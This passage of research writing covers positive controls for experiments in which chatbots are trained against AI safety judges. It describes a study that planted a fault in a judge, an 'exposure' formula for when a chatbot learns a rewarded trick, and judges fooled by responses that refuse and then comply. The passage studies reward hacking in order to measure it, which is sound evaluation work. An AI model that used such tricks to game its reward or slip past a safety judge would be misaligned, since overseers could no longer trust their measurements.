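Suppose an experiment trains a chatbot against a safety judge and the gold standard shows no increase in harm. The judge may have no exploitable faults, the chatbot may not have found the faults that exist, or the gold standard may have missed an increase in harm. A positive control, a run in which researchers already know there is an effect to find, can help distinguish these explanations. If a measurement finds nothing in that run, it is inadequate.

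Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used positive controls in a study of mathematics answers. They trained a small chatbot with a model judge as the only source of reward, while a hidden program checked the answers against the correct ones. In a separate check, this program agreed with human readers on 195 of 200 responses. For one run, they altered the judge to accept any answer that did not follow the required format. The chatbot began to exploit this fault at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. The measurement detected the exploitation, but it would have found nothing if the run had stopped at step 100.

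The researchers also used a judge that earlier work had shown to be exploitable and a negative control that is almost never fooled. The chatbot did not exploit the negative control in any run. Against the exploitable judge, an unprepared chatbot produced only 5 answers of the relevant kinds in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. After the researchers added examples of such answers to the chatbot's earlier training, it exploited the judge in all three runs on hard problems.

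A fault in the judge is therefore not enough for a positive control, because the chatbot also has to stumble on it often enough to learn from it. Lyu and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and works 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3 rewarded responses per step. In the main runs, the chatbot never exploited a trick with an exposure below 1.92. In the 12 runs where the chatbot exploited a trick, it always started with the one that had the highest exposure.

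In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward and a successful trick stood out. But in safety training, a plain refusal already earns nearly the full reward, so the number of steps a chatbot needs to exploit a mathematics judge is a poor guide to how long a safety experiment should run.

A safety experiment would need two controls. The first tests the gold standard alone, by including some responses that the proxy passed but experts have confirmed as harmful. If the gold standard catches all of 50 such responses, its sensitivity to similar responses is at least 94%, at 95% confidence. The second trains a model against a judge with a planted fault, to check that the reported harm rises when real harm does.

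Lee and colleagues accidentally came close to running the second control in the runs that used Jev's yes/no verdict. Qwen3Guard detected the increase in those runs, if it was real, but not the one that gpt-oss detected in the WildGuard runs. A planted fault would have exposed this possible weakness in Qwen3Guard only if it had rewarded responses that start with a refusal and then comply. Researchers therefore have to guess which faults a chatbot might exploit, and a successful control covers only those.
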